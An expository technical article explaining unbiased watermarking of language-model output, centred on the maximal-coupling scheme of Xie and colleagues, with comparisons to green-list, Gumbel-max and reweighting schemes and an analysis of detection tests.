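# Unbiased watermarking of language-model text by maximal coupling

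## Text watermarks from 2022 to 2024: biased green lists and unbiased alternatives

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone with the secret key can test a passage for it and estimate how likely it is that the model wrote the passage. Some watermarks push the model towards certain words and away from others, which changes what it writes. A watermark is unbiased if every word keeps the probability the model gave it, averaged over all the keys the provider could have picked. In *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (November 2024), Xie, Li and colleagues proposed an unbiased watermark that borrows from two older designs. The Journal of the American Statistical Association published the paper in 2025.

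Providers now mark text largely because the EU's AI Act requires them to mark AI output. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives this duty as the reason for the watermark in new Claude models.

### Sampling and the key

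A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability P(w) to every token w in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, P. A sampler then draws one token at random from P and appends it to the text.

The watermark goes into the random draw. A watermarking sampler replaces the usual random numbers with numbers that look random but that the provider can compute again later. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and either "overcast" or "grey" would do as the next word. The key and the few preceding words determine the choice, instead of an arbitrary random number, and a key holder can later check whether a long run of such choices agrees with the key. After "2 + 2 =" there is no real choice, so the draw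 can't carry a signal. Every scheme of this kind therefore needs text with enough entropy, meaning steps at which P spreads its probability over several tokens.

Watermarking schemes usually make the numbers recoverable by applying a pseudorandom function, a deterministic function whose outputs look random, to the secret key and the previous k tokens (the context). The detector needs only the finished text and the key. At each position, it applies the same function to the key and the preceding k tokens to recover the numbers the sampler used.

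A watermark with a small k survives editing better, because changing one token changes the context for the next k positions, and the detector computes the wrong numbers there. But short contexts recur more often within a text, and each time one recurs it produces the same numbers, which causes much of the trouble described below. In 2023, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues avoided contexts altogether. Their provider generates a long list of numbers in advance, and the detector searches for the alignment between the list and the text. Xie and colleagues decided against this, partly because the search may require a lot of computation for long texts.

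### Green and red lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used the pseudorandom numbers to divide the vocabulary. At each step a hash of the previous token seeds a random number generator, which sorts all tokens into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version the lists are of equal size. Write g for the green mass, the total probability that the model gives to green tokens at that step. The "hard" scheme never samples a red token, and it replaces P by

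Q(w) = P(w) / g if w is green, and Q(w) = 0 if w is red.

Detection is a matter of counting. Someone who writes without the key lands on green tokens about half the time, so the chance of T tokens without a single red one is 1/2^T. For a text with G green tokens out of T, the detector computes how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a z-score threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. A 16-token text reaches it if every token is green. The detector needs the key and the text but not the model, so a third party could run it with little compute.

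The weakness of the hard scheme is plain from their own example. In most text "Obama" follows "Barack" almost with certainty, and if "Obama" happens to be red, the model cannot produce it. Their "soft" green-red list watermark only leans towards green. A model first gives each token a score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The soft scheme adds a constant bonus δ to the score of every green token. In terms of probabilities, this gives

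Q(w) = e^δ P(w) / C if w is green, and Q(w) = P(w) / C if w is red, where C = 1 + (e^δ − 1) g.

With g = 0.5 and δ = 1, the chance of a green token rises from 50% to about 73%. A token that has nearly all the probability keeps most of it on either list, so the model is still very likely to choose "Obama", and that position adds little to the count. The detector is the same as before, but it needs more text because the surplus of green tokens is smaller. In a trial with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, texts of 200 tokens contained about 160 green ones on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance. A larger δ makes detection easier but distorts the text more.

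### Why random lists do not remove the bias

One might hope that the distortion cancels out. Every token is green as often as it is red, so over many keys its gains and losses ought to balance. To see whether they do, we need a precise definition. Let S(P, ξ) be the token that the sampler returns when the model supplies P and the key supplies the pseudorandom numbers ξ. The sampler is unbiased if, for every distribution P and every token w,

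Pr[S(P, ξ) = w] = P(w),

where the probability runs over ξ and over any further randomness the sampler uses. The definition concerns the average over keys. Under one particular key the choices do depend on ξ, and they must, or the detector would have nothing to find.

Xie and colleagues tested the soft scheme against this definition with a vocabulary of two tokens, heads and tails, and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9. At each step one token is green, with heads and tails equally likely, and δ = 1.

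- If heads is green, its probability becomes 0.9e / (0.9e + 0.1), or about 0.961.
- If heads is red, it becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e), or about 0.768.

The average is about 0.864. Heads gains 0.061 in the good case and loses 0.132 in the bad one, because a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1 but can fall much further. Tails goes from 0.1 to 0.136, an increase of more than a third. The hard scheme does far worse on the same coin because it always returns the green token, so heads comes up half the time. In *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made the same point with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. They showed that the likelier token loses probability on average for every positive δ, so lowering the bonus shrinks the bias without removing it.

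However, a watermark that is unbiased at each step can still bias the text as a whole. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* that unbiased steps preserve the probabilities of whole sequences if the pseudorandom numbers at different steps are independent. They also gave an extreme example without independence, in which every flip of a fair coin uses the same pseudorandom number. Each flip is fair on its own, but the output is always all zeros or all ones. With independence, the watermarked and original text have the same distribution, averaged over keys, so any measure of quality has the same expected value for both.

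### The Gumbel-max rule and repeated contexts

An unbiased scheme existed before the green lists did. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI, described it in November 2022 in a talk he posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. In what became known as the Gumbel-max watermark, the key and the context produce a separate number U(w), uniform between 0 and 1, for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

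log U(w) / P(w).

The logarithm is negative, so dividing it by a small probability makes it much more negative. An unlikely token is therefore chosen only if its U is very close to 1. With the 0.9 coin, if U is 0.5 for heads, tails is chosen only if its U is above 0.926.

The rule selects each token w with probability exactly P(w). The quantity −log U(w) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average, and dividing it by P(w) gives the waiting time for an event with rate P(w). The sampler picks the token whose event comes first. Among independent events of this kind, each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates add up to 1, so the share for token w is P(w). Watermarked text can be detected because its tokens tend to have values of U close to 1, unlike the tokens in other text. Claude's watermark is a version of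 Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic places in the family that goes back to Aaronson's proposal.

The proof assumes fresh random numbers at each step, but the scheme computes them from the key and the context. These fix every U(w), so for a given P the sampler can return only one token. Suppose k = 2 and the phrase "on the" appears a second time. The values of U are the same as before, and the next token is too, unless the rest of the text has changed P enough to select a different one. That token lengthens the repeated phrase, so the following context is also a repeat, and the text can fall into a loop. A user who asks the same question again may also get much the same reply. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, understood Aaronson's guarantee to hold only as long as nobody sees two outputs that share a substring of a certain length.

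This affects green lists less. A repeated context produces the same list, but the sampler still draws at random from Q, so the second draw can differ from the first. But repetition can mislead the detector. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that contains "Barack Obama" twenty times collects twenty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended counting each repeated phrase only once.

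For generation, the standard remedy is repeated context masking, which both Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues built into their schemes. The sampler records the contexts it has used, and when one recurs, it skips the watermark for that step and draws from P with ordinary randomness. This restores the independence that the proof needs, but leaves some tokens without a signal. To protect several answers taken together, the sampler must keep the record from one answer to the next. The remedy is only partial in practice, as Xie and colleagues still measured more repeated phrases from the Gumbel-max watermark than from the schemes that keep some randomness of their own.

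### Reweighting and binary coding

Hu and colleagues proposed two unbiased schemes. Both treat the tokens as segments laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. δ-reweight (unrelated to the bonus δ) uses a single pseudorandom number and picks the token at that point on the line. As with Gumbel-max, the choice of token is deterministic once the key has fixed the number.

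Their γ-reweight uses the key only to shuffle the order of the tokens on the line. It then discards the left half, doubles the right half, and samples at random from what remains. With the 0.9 coin, if heads comes first, the right half contains 0.4 of heads and 0.1 of tails, which double to 0.8 and 0.2. If tails comes first, the right half is all heads. The average for heads is (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9, its original probability. The same argument works for any vocabulary, because each order is as likely as its reverse, and any part of a token discarded in one order is doubled in the other.

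DiPmark, by Wu and colleagues, is a gentler version of γ-reweight with an adjustable parameter α between 0 and 0.5. It removes the stretch of the line from 0 to α, leaves the middle alone, and doubles the stretch from 1 − α to 1. At α = 0.5 the middle vanishes and the result is γ-reweight. DiPmark also has a simpler detector. The detector of Hu and colleagues needs the prompt and the model's own probabilities, whereas DiPmark's counts green tokens, which are those at the end of the shuffled order. Xie and colleagues pointed out that α cuts the line by probability, while the green list cuts it by number of tokens. The two cuts can fall in different places, so the scheme does not always favour all the green tokens. This makes the count noisier than it could be, and the provider has to tune two parameters together.

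Christ and colleagues took a cryptographic approach and required something stronger than unbiasedness, that no efficient test can tell the watermarked model from the original, even for a user who sends as many prompts as they like. Their scheme writes each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and generates the bits one by one. If the model gives probability p to a 1, the scheme takes a pseudorandom number u and outputs 1 when u ≤ p, and 0 otherwise. Since u is uniform, a 1 appears with probability exactly p. The detector scores each bit as ln(1/u) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is a 0. The average score per bit is 1 for unwatermarked text and 1 plus the bit's entropy in nats for watermarked text, or about 1.33 when p = 0.9.

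The scheme keeps the numbers from repeating by generating the opening of each answer with true randomness until it has accumulated enough entropy, then using that opening as the seed for the rest. Two answers almost never share an opening, so they almost never share numbers. The detector is not given the length of the opening, so it has to try every possible length. An edit within the opening changes the seed, which in the basic version destroys the rest of the signal.

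Xie and colleagues present the problem as a choice between Gumbel-max, which is faithful to P but deterministic, and the green-red lists, which are random but biased. This overstates the gap, because γ-reweight and DiPmark were already both unbiased and random. However, they lacked a detector that works without the model and picks up a strong signal without delicate tuning. The remaining question was whether a watermark with such a detector could be unbiased and still sample at random once the key is fixed.

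## The November 2024 scheme: how maximal coupling leaves token probabilities unchanged

Xie and colleagues start from the hard green list, which distorts the model's output badly, and add a correction that restores the original probabilities. A pseudorandom number determines when the correction applies. The detector can recompute this number and use it to look for traces of the correction in the finished text.

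### The coupling algorithm

A coupling of two distributions makes one draw from each. Each draw follows its own distribution, but the two may depend on each other. A maximal coupling makes the draws agree as often as possible. Here P is the model's next-token distribution and Q is any other distribution over the same tokens, such as one that favours green tokens.

For each token w, the part that P and Q share is min(P(w), Q(w)), the overlap. The part of P that Q fails to cover is max(0, P(w) − Q(w)), the excess. The total overlap is

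p = Σ min(P(w), Q(w)),

and because the probabilities in P add up to 1, the total excess is 1 − p. The sampler takes a number ζ, uniform between 0 and 1, which we can call the coin.

- If ζ ≤ p, the sampler draws from the overlap, where token w has probability min(P(w), Q(w)) / p.
- If ζ > p, it draws from the excess, where token w has probability max(0, P(w) − Q(w)) / (1 − p).

The proof that the result follows P takes two lines. The first case occurs with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, which cancel the two denominators:

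Pr[w] = min(P(w), Q(w)) + max(0, P(w) − Q(w)).

If P(w) ≥ Q(w), this is Q(w) + P(w) − Q(w) = P(w). If P(w) < Q(w), it is P(w) + 0 = P(w). The result holds for any distribution Q, however distorted.

A token from the overlap can serve as a draw from both distributions, so the two draws agree with probability p. No method can make them agree more often, because the probability that both draws equal w is at most min(P(w), Q(w)). Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up large models, uses the same construction. A small model proposes a token from its distribution Q, and the large model either keeps it or replaces it with one from the excess.

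### The rule for a hard green list

Xie and colleagues take the hard green list as Q, which raises the green tokens and rules out the red ones. The overlap therefore consists of the green tokens at their original probabilities, and p equals the green mass g. The excess consists of all the red tokens. The algorithm reduces to one rule:

- If ζ ≤ g, sample a green token, with probabilities P(w) / g.
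- If ζ > g, sample a red token, with probabilities P(w) / (1 − g).

In other words, the coin chooses a list, and each list wins with the total probability that the model gave to its tokens. Ordinary randomness then chooses a token within the list. (If the green tokens have no probability at all, Q is undefined and the sampler simply draws from P.)

Suppose the model is choosing between cat, dog, bird and fish, and the key has made dog and bird green. Then g = 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. The table shows what the sampler does for two values of the coin and on average over all values.

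| Token | List | P | If ζ = 0.2 | If ζ = 0.7 | Average over ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | 0.50 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.55 × 0.909 = 0.50 |
| dog | green | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.45 × 0.667 = 0.30 |
| bird | green | 0.15 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.45 × 0.333 = 0.15 |
| fish | red | 0.05 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.55 × 0.091 = 0.05 |

Every coin value up to 0.45 has the same effect as 0.2, and every value above 0.45 has the same effect as 0.7. The hard scheme without the coupling would always sample as in the ζ = 0.2 column, so cat could never appear under this list.

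The rule has no parameter like the soft green list's bonus δ or DiPmark's α. A provider still has to choose the context length k and the size of the green list, which Xie and colleagues set to half the vocabulary in their experiments. Two pseudorandom functions of the previous k tokens produce the list and the coin.

Averaged over the coin, the finished scheme produces a green token with probability g, the same as without a watermark, so counting green tokens alone would not reveal the watermark. The paper's abstract describes the method as "subtly increasing the generation probability for green tokens", which is true of Q but not of the finished scheme.

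### The signal in the coin

The detector can find a link between a token's colour and the value of the coin. A token is green exactly when ζ ≤ g. Since the coin is uniform on [0, 1], it is uniform on [0, g] given that the token is green, and uniform on [g, 1] given that the token is red. In the example, the coin averages 0.225 for green tokens and 0.725 for red tokens.

When someone writes without the key, their choice of word is independent of the coin, so the coin is uniform on [0, 1] for both colours, with an average of 0.5. The detector therefore recomputes the list and the coin at each position and checks whether green tokens tend to have small coin values and red tokens large ones. It needs neither P nor g.

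A token gives information about the coin only through its colour. The coin is uniform on [0, 0.45] whether the green token is dog or bird, because the draw within the list uses randomness that the detector cannot access.

The signal is weak when the likely tokens share a colour. If g is close to 1, the interval [0, g] is almost the whole range, so a green token is very weak evidence of the watermark. A red token would be strong evidence, but one hardly ever appears. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, g must be close to 0 or 1, and no watermark could add much signal. But g can also be close to 0 or 1 when the model has a real choice. If three synonyms each have a probability of one third, a random half of the vocabulary puts all three on the same side about a quarter of the time, and the step then carries no signal. The Gumbel-max watermark would still produce a signal from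 that choice because it assigns a number to every token.

### One pseudorandom bit per token

The rule extends the bit-by-bit scheme of Christ and colleagues. In that scheme, the probability that a token's first bit is 1 equals the total probability of all tokens whose code begins with 1. If we call those tokens green, this probability is the green mass. Christ and colleagues set the first bit to 1 when the pseudorandom number is at most the green mass, which is the coin rule of Xie and colleagues.

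After the first bit, Christ and colleagues use a new pseudorandom number for each remaining bit, so the key determines the whole token. Xie and colleagues use the key only for the first bit, the colour, and choose the rest with ordinary randomness. The four-token distribution above has about 1.65 bits of entropy, of which the colour accounts for 0.99. The other 0.66 bits cannot help the detector, but they allow the model to give different answers in the same context.

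The coupling scheme lacks the cryptographic guarantee of Christ and colleagues because it computes its pseudorandom numbers from the previous k tokens, so the numbers repeat whenever those tokens do.

### One list for every step

The proof shows that the token probabilities equal P for each green list separately, without averaging over lists. The coin must be uniform and independent of the list, but the list can stay the same from one token to the next. A provider could therefore draw one green list at the start, use it for every text, and compute only the coin at each step.

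Biased watermarks had used a permanent list before. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) describes the Unigram watermark of Zhao and colleagues, which derives a single green list from the key and adds a fixed bonus to the scores of its tokens, so the same half of the vocabulary gets a boost in every text. With the coupling, a permanent list favours no word on average. However, the coupled version lacks one advantage of Unigram, in which replacing one word cannot alter the colour of its neighbours. With the coupling, the replacement still changes the coins at the next k positions, even though the colours stay the same.

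Xie and colleagues tested the single list on two small models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, with two sets of 200 questions and contexts of two and four tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught slightly more watermarked answers than with changing lists in some settings and slightly fewer in others. The difference was at most three percentage points, or six of the 200 answers per setting, so using a single list or changing lists seems to matter little for detection.

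Whether the list is permanent may matter more for secrecy. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a permanent list would help an attacker to learn the key and fool the detector. Under the rule, an attacker who repeatedly asks for the next word in the same context, with the same key, sees tokens of only one colour. This reveals little about other contexts if the list changes with the context, but if the list is permanent, the attacker can combine the groups from many contexts and gradually reconstruct the two lists. Repeated context masking would limit this if the provider kept the record from one answer to the next.

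### A softer version and the signal it loses

The hard rule excludes an entire list of tokens at each step. For very long texts, which have more signal than detection needs, Xie and colleagues suggest using the soft green list as Q instead. The coupling works for any Q, so the output still follows P.

The soft list divides the probability of each red token by C = 1 + (e^δ − 1)g. The overlap then contains all the green mass and a fraction 1/C of the red mass, which gives

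p = g + (1 − g) / C.

In the example with δ = 1, C is about 1.77 and p is about 0.76. A coin up to 0.76 allows both colours, and a higher coin allows only red. The coin behind a green token is now uniform on [0, 0.76] instead of [0, 0.45], so its average rises from 0.225 to 0.38. Red tokens lose signal too, because more than half of them now come with a coin below 0.76. Their average coin falls from 0.725 to about 0.60, closer to the 0.5 of ordinary text.

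Xie and colleagues give a slightly different upper limit for green tokens, g + (1 − g)/e^δ, or about 0.65 in the example. This limit is correct for the speculative-decoding form of the algorithm, where the sampler draws a token from Q and rejects it if ζ is greater than P(w)/Q(w). Both forms produce tokens that follow P, but they link the coin to the colour in different ways. In both, the interval is longer than [0, g] and the signal is weaker.

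### "Unbiased" under a single fixed key

All of these guarantees average over the coin, and therefore over keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. Fixing the key and the context also fixes the lists and the coin, so the sampler can choose from only one of the two lists. If the coin for the context in the example is 0.2, users will get dog or bird however often they ask, and never cat, the most likely word, unless the sampler skips the watermark at that step.

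The rule can exclude even a near-certain word, whereas the biased soft list never excludes a word completely. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 after "Barack", the rule excludes it for up to one key in a hundred. Under such a key, every watermarked draw in that context gives some other word.

We can compare the schemes by measuring how far the sampler's distribution under one key lies from P. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged this distance over keys to measure distortion under a repeated key. They proved that the average for Gumbel-max is 1 − Σ P(w)². Under one key, Gumbel-max always returns the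 same token w, so its distribution lies at a distance of 1 − P(w) from P, and the key selects that token with probability P(w).

The corresponding formula for the coupling scheme is derived here and does not come from either paper. With probability g the coin selects green, which raises the total probability of the green tokens from g to 1, a distance of 1 − g. With probability 1 − g it selects red, which lowers that total from g to 0, a distance of g. The expected distance is

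g(1 − g) + (1 − g)g = 2g(1 − g).

This never exceeds the figure for Gumbel-max. If two tokens are drawn independently from P, 2g(1 − g) is the probability that they have different colours, and 1 − Σ P(w)² is the probability that they are different tokens. Tokens of different colours are always different tokens, so the first probability is at most the second.

For the biased soft list, the distance is the gain in green mass, e^δ g/C − g. The next table applies these formulas to the four-token example and also includes γ-reweight, in which the key shuffles the token order. These figures are also derived here. The second-to-last column averages over the six ways of making two of the four tokens green or, for γ-reweight, over all token orders.

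| Scheme | Distance with dog and bird green | Distance averaged over lists or orders | Average output equals P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.64 (uses no list) | 0.64 | yes |
| Maximal coupling, hard list | 0.50 | 0.42 | yes |
| γ-reweight | uses no list | 0.43 | yes |
| Soft green list, δ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | no |

So under one fixed key, the biased watermark can distort a given step less than the unbiased ones do. But its errors do not cancel out as the key varies. Averaged over the six lists, the soft scheme gives cat a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.50.

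A provider cannot reduce the distance to zero without losing the watermark. As Wu, Chen and colleagues pointed out, a scheme at zero distance from P samples from P whatever the key is, so it leaves no signal. In the coupling scheme, distortion and signal both depend on g(1 − g). If we replace the coin ζ by 1 − ζ for red tokens, so that small values count as evidence for either colour, the average in watermarked text is 0.5 − g(1 − g), which is below 0.5 by exactly half the expected distance.

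How much a watermark changes a whole text depends on more than its distortion at a single step. Wu, Chen and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the average perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, with and without a watermark. On summaries, the average gap per prompt was 1.89 for Gumbel-max and 0.55 for the soft list at δ = 1, which matches their order in the table. Two sets of unwatermarked answers differed by 0.30. But γ-reweight had a gap of only 0.38, smaller than the soft list's, although its single-step distance in the example is about twice as large. A likely reason is that a text passes through many contexts, each with its own pseudorandom numbers, so the distortions of an unbiased scheme partly cancel while those of a biased scheme add up. The experiment predates the coupling scheme, which would probably behave like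 γ-reweight because it has a similar single-step distance in the example and also keeps some ordinary randomness.

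## How the watermark is detected, and what the theorems guarantee

In watermarked text, green tokens tend to have small coins and red tokens tend to have large ones, while in unwatermarked text the coins are uniform on [0, 1] for both colours. A test has to turn this difference into a single number for the whole text.

### One score for both colours

Xie and colleagues put the two colours on one scale by reversing the coin for red tokens. The score of a token is

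ζ′ = ζ if the token is green, and ζ′ = 1 − ζ if it is red.

Their sum test adds up the scores and flags the text if the total is too small.

In unmarked text, ζ and 1 − ζ are both uniform, so the score has mean 0.5 and variance 1/12 regardless of how many tokens are green. If the provider uses one permanent green list, an author who favours green words would look suspicious in a test that counts green tokens, but those word choices would not affect the sum test.

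In marked text, a token is green with probability g, and its score then averages g/2. It is red with probability 1 − g, and its score then averages (1 − g)/2. This gives the mean quoted earlier:

g · g/2 + (1 − g) · (1 − g)/2 = 0.5 − g(1 − g).

Each token therefore lowers the expected total by g(1 − g), which is at most 0.25. The total for n unmarked tokens has a standard deviation of √(n/12). If g is the same at every step, the expected z-score, counted in standard deviations below the unmarked mean, is

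z = n g(1 − g) / √(n/12) = g(1 − g) √(12n).

At g = 0.5 this is about 0.87√n. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance of a green token under the soft green list, which is e^δ / (1 + e^δ) when the lists are equal in size and the vocabulary is large. The z-score for the count of green tokens is then 0.46√n at δ = 1 and 0.76√n at δ = 2.

An even split is the best case for the coupling. The table adds the coin from the earlier examples, which lands heads with probability 0.9, with heads and tails on different lists. Its figures are derived here and averaged over whether heads or tails is green.

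| Scheme | z-score at g = 0.5 | Tokens for an expected z of 4 | z-score for the 0.9 coin | Tokens for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal coupling, sum test | 0.87√n | 21 | 0.31√n | 165 |
| Soft green list, δ = 1 | 0.46√n | 75 | 0.19√n | 430 |
| Soft green list, δ = 2 | 0.76√n | 28 | 0.44√n | 84 |

The coupling beats the soft list at δ = 1 in both cases, but at δ = 2 the soft list does better on the skewed coin. It does so by distorting the output, so that heads comes up only 77% of the time on average.

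### Predictable text

When the text is so predictable that g = 0.99, each token lowers the expected total by only 0.0099, and the expected z-score reaches 4 after about 13,600 tokens.

Real text mixes open choices with forced ones, and the forced tokens add noise to the total without adding signal. Suppose one token in five has g = 0.5 and the rest are forced. The average drop is then 0.05 per token, and the sum test needs about 530 tokens. A detector that could skip the forced tokens would need only about 107. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes an option of this kind in Meta's TextSeal watermark. A second language model estimates how open each choice was, and the detector gives less weight to predictable tokens. Detection with this option requires a language model.

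Sander and colleagues also proved that in any unbiased scheme, the evidence per token cannot exceed the entropy that the key removes from the choice of token. In the coupling scheme, this limit is the entropy of the colour. A detector that knew g at each step would reach the limit exactly, because its average log-likelihood ratio is g ln(1/g) + (1 − g) ln(1/(1 − g)), which is the colour's entropy. The sum test does not use g and extracts less evidence from the same text.

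### Repeated phrases

The z-score assumes that the scores of unmarked text are independent. Repeated phrases can violate this assumption and make the sum test unreliable, as they can with a count of green tokens.

Xie and colleagues therefore score each distinct sequence of k + 1 tokens (the context plus the next token) only once. Scoring each context only once would be stricter, but it would discard cases where a random sampler follows the same context with different tokens.

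Two different continuations of one context still share a coin, so their scores are not fully independent under this rule. The two scores are equal if the tokens have the same colour and add up to 1 if the colours differ. With lists that change with the context, these cases are about equally likely in unmarked text, so the spread of the total stays roughly right. But the extra scores are of little use if the sampler also applies repeated context masking, as it did in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, because the later token then carries no signal.

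Some evidence suggests that pseudorandom numbers are good enough in practice. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, ran several detectors for the Gumbel-max watermark on 5,000 unwatermarked texts. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the measured rates were between 0.6% and 1.4%.

### Whether another coupling would give a stronger signal

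Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*, asked which link between key and token is best for detecting a single token. Their scheme also splits the vocabulary into two lists, but the key supplies one fair bit instead of a continuous coin. Each value of the bit corresponds to one list, and the sampler picks a token from the matching list as often as it can without changing P. This is a maximal coupling of the bit and the token's list, whereas Xie and colleagues couple P with a distorted distribution Q.

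The detector calls a token marked if its list agrees with the bit. If half the tokens it sees are marked, it is right with probability

½ (1 + min(g, 1 − g)).

The maximum is ¾, at g = 0.5, and no unbiased scheme with a single key bit can exceed it. Tsur and colleagues also found that, for this kind of test, equal-sized lists work best when the model's probabilities are as unfavourable as possible, given a cap on the most likely token's probability. Xie and colleagues used equal-sized lists in their experiments.

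If a detector for the scheme of Xie and colleagues records only whether each coin is below or above ½, the resulting bit agrees with the colour exactly as often as in the scheme of Tsur and colleagues. Counting agreements gives a z-score of 2 min(g, 1 − g) √n, a figure derived here. The count gives a higher z-score than the sum test only when g is between about 0.42 and 0.58. At g = 0.5 the count gives √n and the sum test gives 0.87√n, while at g = 0.9 the count gives 0.20√n and the sum test gives 0.31√n. Since the green mass g is often far from one half, it is probably better to keep each coin's exact value.

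This shows that we can conclude little about whole texts from the best test for one token, and Tsur and colleagues left most of the theory for whole texts to later work. Their experiments compared the scheme only with the soft green list. In simulated texts of 50 tokens, when the most likely token had a probability of 0.5, the scheme's watermark was easier to detect than the soft list's at every δ they tried. When that probability was 0.8, the soft list's watermark was easier to detect at the higher values of δ, consistent with the table above. When a language model answered long-form questions, the scheme's average z-score was 3.4, compared with 2.6 for the soft list at δ = 1 and 5.9 at δ = 3.

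More lists would raise the ceiling for a single token, to ⅚ with three. In the language-model tests, however, three lists gave a higher z-score than two on only three of six tasks. With more lists, the key also determines more of each choice, so the output varies less under a fixed key.

### Edited text as a mixture

If someone replaces a token without knowing the key, the new token's colour is unrelated to the coin, and its score is uniform again. Xie and colleagues therefore model edited text as a mixture in which a share ε of the tokens still carries the signal and the rest look like unmarked text. The expected z-score shrinks in proportion to ε, so a text that has lost the signal in half its tokens must be four times as long to give the same z-score.

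For any fixed ε above 0 and any fixed g below 1, both the sum test and subtler tests succeed once the text is long enough. To tell the tests apart, the theorems make the problem harder as the text grows. They use only the green tokens, of which there are m, and set

ε = m^(−p) and 1 − g = m^(−q),

with p and q between 0 and 1. A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. A test succeeds if its false positive rate and its miss rate add up to a total that tends to 0 as m grows. If the best possible total tends to 1, no test beats guessing. The results are:

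- If 2p + q is above 1, no test beats guessing.
- If 2p + q is below 1, the likelihood ratio test and higher criticism both succeed.
- The sum test succeeds if p + q is below ½. If p + q is above ½, the share of marked texts it catches stays below some limit short of 100%.

The version given here follows the paper's formal theorems, and the proofs confirm it. The paper's introduction instead swaps p and q in the first boundary and describes the sum test as rejecting large sums. Xie and colleagues add, without a separate proof, that the same guarantees hold for the combined score of green and red tokens.

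The likelihood ratio test compares how probable the coins are under the two explanations. A real detector cannot run it, because it requires g at every step and the surviving share. Higher criticism, which the statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed for finding a few abnormal values among many normal ones, requires neither. Let F(x) be the share of coins no larger than x. The statistic is

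HC = the maximum over x of √m (F(x) − x) / √(x(1 − x)).

For each threshold x, the expression is a z-score for the number of coins below x, and higher criticism picks the threshold with the largest z-score. The formula in the paper's main text lacks the square root in the denominator, but the appendix and Li and colleagues' version include it. In practice, Xie and colleagues ignore coins below 1/m because a single tiny value can make the statistic huge.

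### Why the boundaries differ

The sum test uses every coin. Each surviving token lowers the expected sum by (1 − g)/2, for a total reduction of m^(1−p−q)/2, while the random variation grows like √m. The signal outgrows the noise only if 1 − p − q is above ½, so the boundary is p + q = ½.

Higher criticism can concentrate on the narrow range just above g, where the coin of a surviving green token never falls. Unmarked text has about m^(1−q) coins in this range, and that count varies randomly by about its square root, m^((1−q)/2). Marked text is missing a fraction ε of these coins, or m^(1−q−p). The shortage grows faster than the random variation if 1 − q − p > (1 − q)/2, which simplifies to 2p + q < 1.

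If p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, then p + q is 0.6, which is too high for the sum test, but 2p + q is 0.8, which is low enough for higher criticism. The table gives the signal strength at two lengths, calculated from these formulas.

| | m = 1,000 | m = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving share ε | 25% | 10% |
| Green mass g | 0.937 | 0.990 |
| Expected z-score of the sum | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Expected z-score at the threshold x = g | 2.1 | 3.2 |

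At the greater length, the watermark lowers the sum by 50, but the sum of unmarked coins varies by about 91. Unmarked text has 1,000 coins above 0.99, give or take 31, and marked text has about 900.

The last row makes higher criticism look better than it is, because the detector does not know g and has to search all thresholds. Some thresholds will look suspicious by chance, so the test needs stronger evidence to flag a text.

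### Simulations

To measure how much this search weakens detection, Xie and colleagues drew artificial coin values for 100 to 100,000 green tokens. In each setting, they simulated 2,000 marked and 2,000 unmarked texts and set the false positive rate to 1%.

For long texts, the results followed the theory. On the line p + q = ½, the sum test caught about 30% of marked texts at every length. The formulas predict this, because the expected z-score on that line is always √3, or about 1.73, and the 1% threshold is 2.33. The detection rate of higher criticism rose towards 100% on the same line, though more slowly when fewer tokens survived. On the line 2p + q = 1, the detection rates of both tests fell towards zero.

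However, the sum test tended to detect more watermarked texts with up to about 1,000 green tokens, or about 2,000 tokens in total, since about half the tokens are green. This was true even in settings where higher criticism performs better on sufficiently long texts. Higher criticism values for unmarked texts have a long upper tail, which raises the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, whereas their sums are nearly symmetric. The sum test is therefore the better choice for answers of ordinary length, despite its weaker guarantee.

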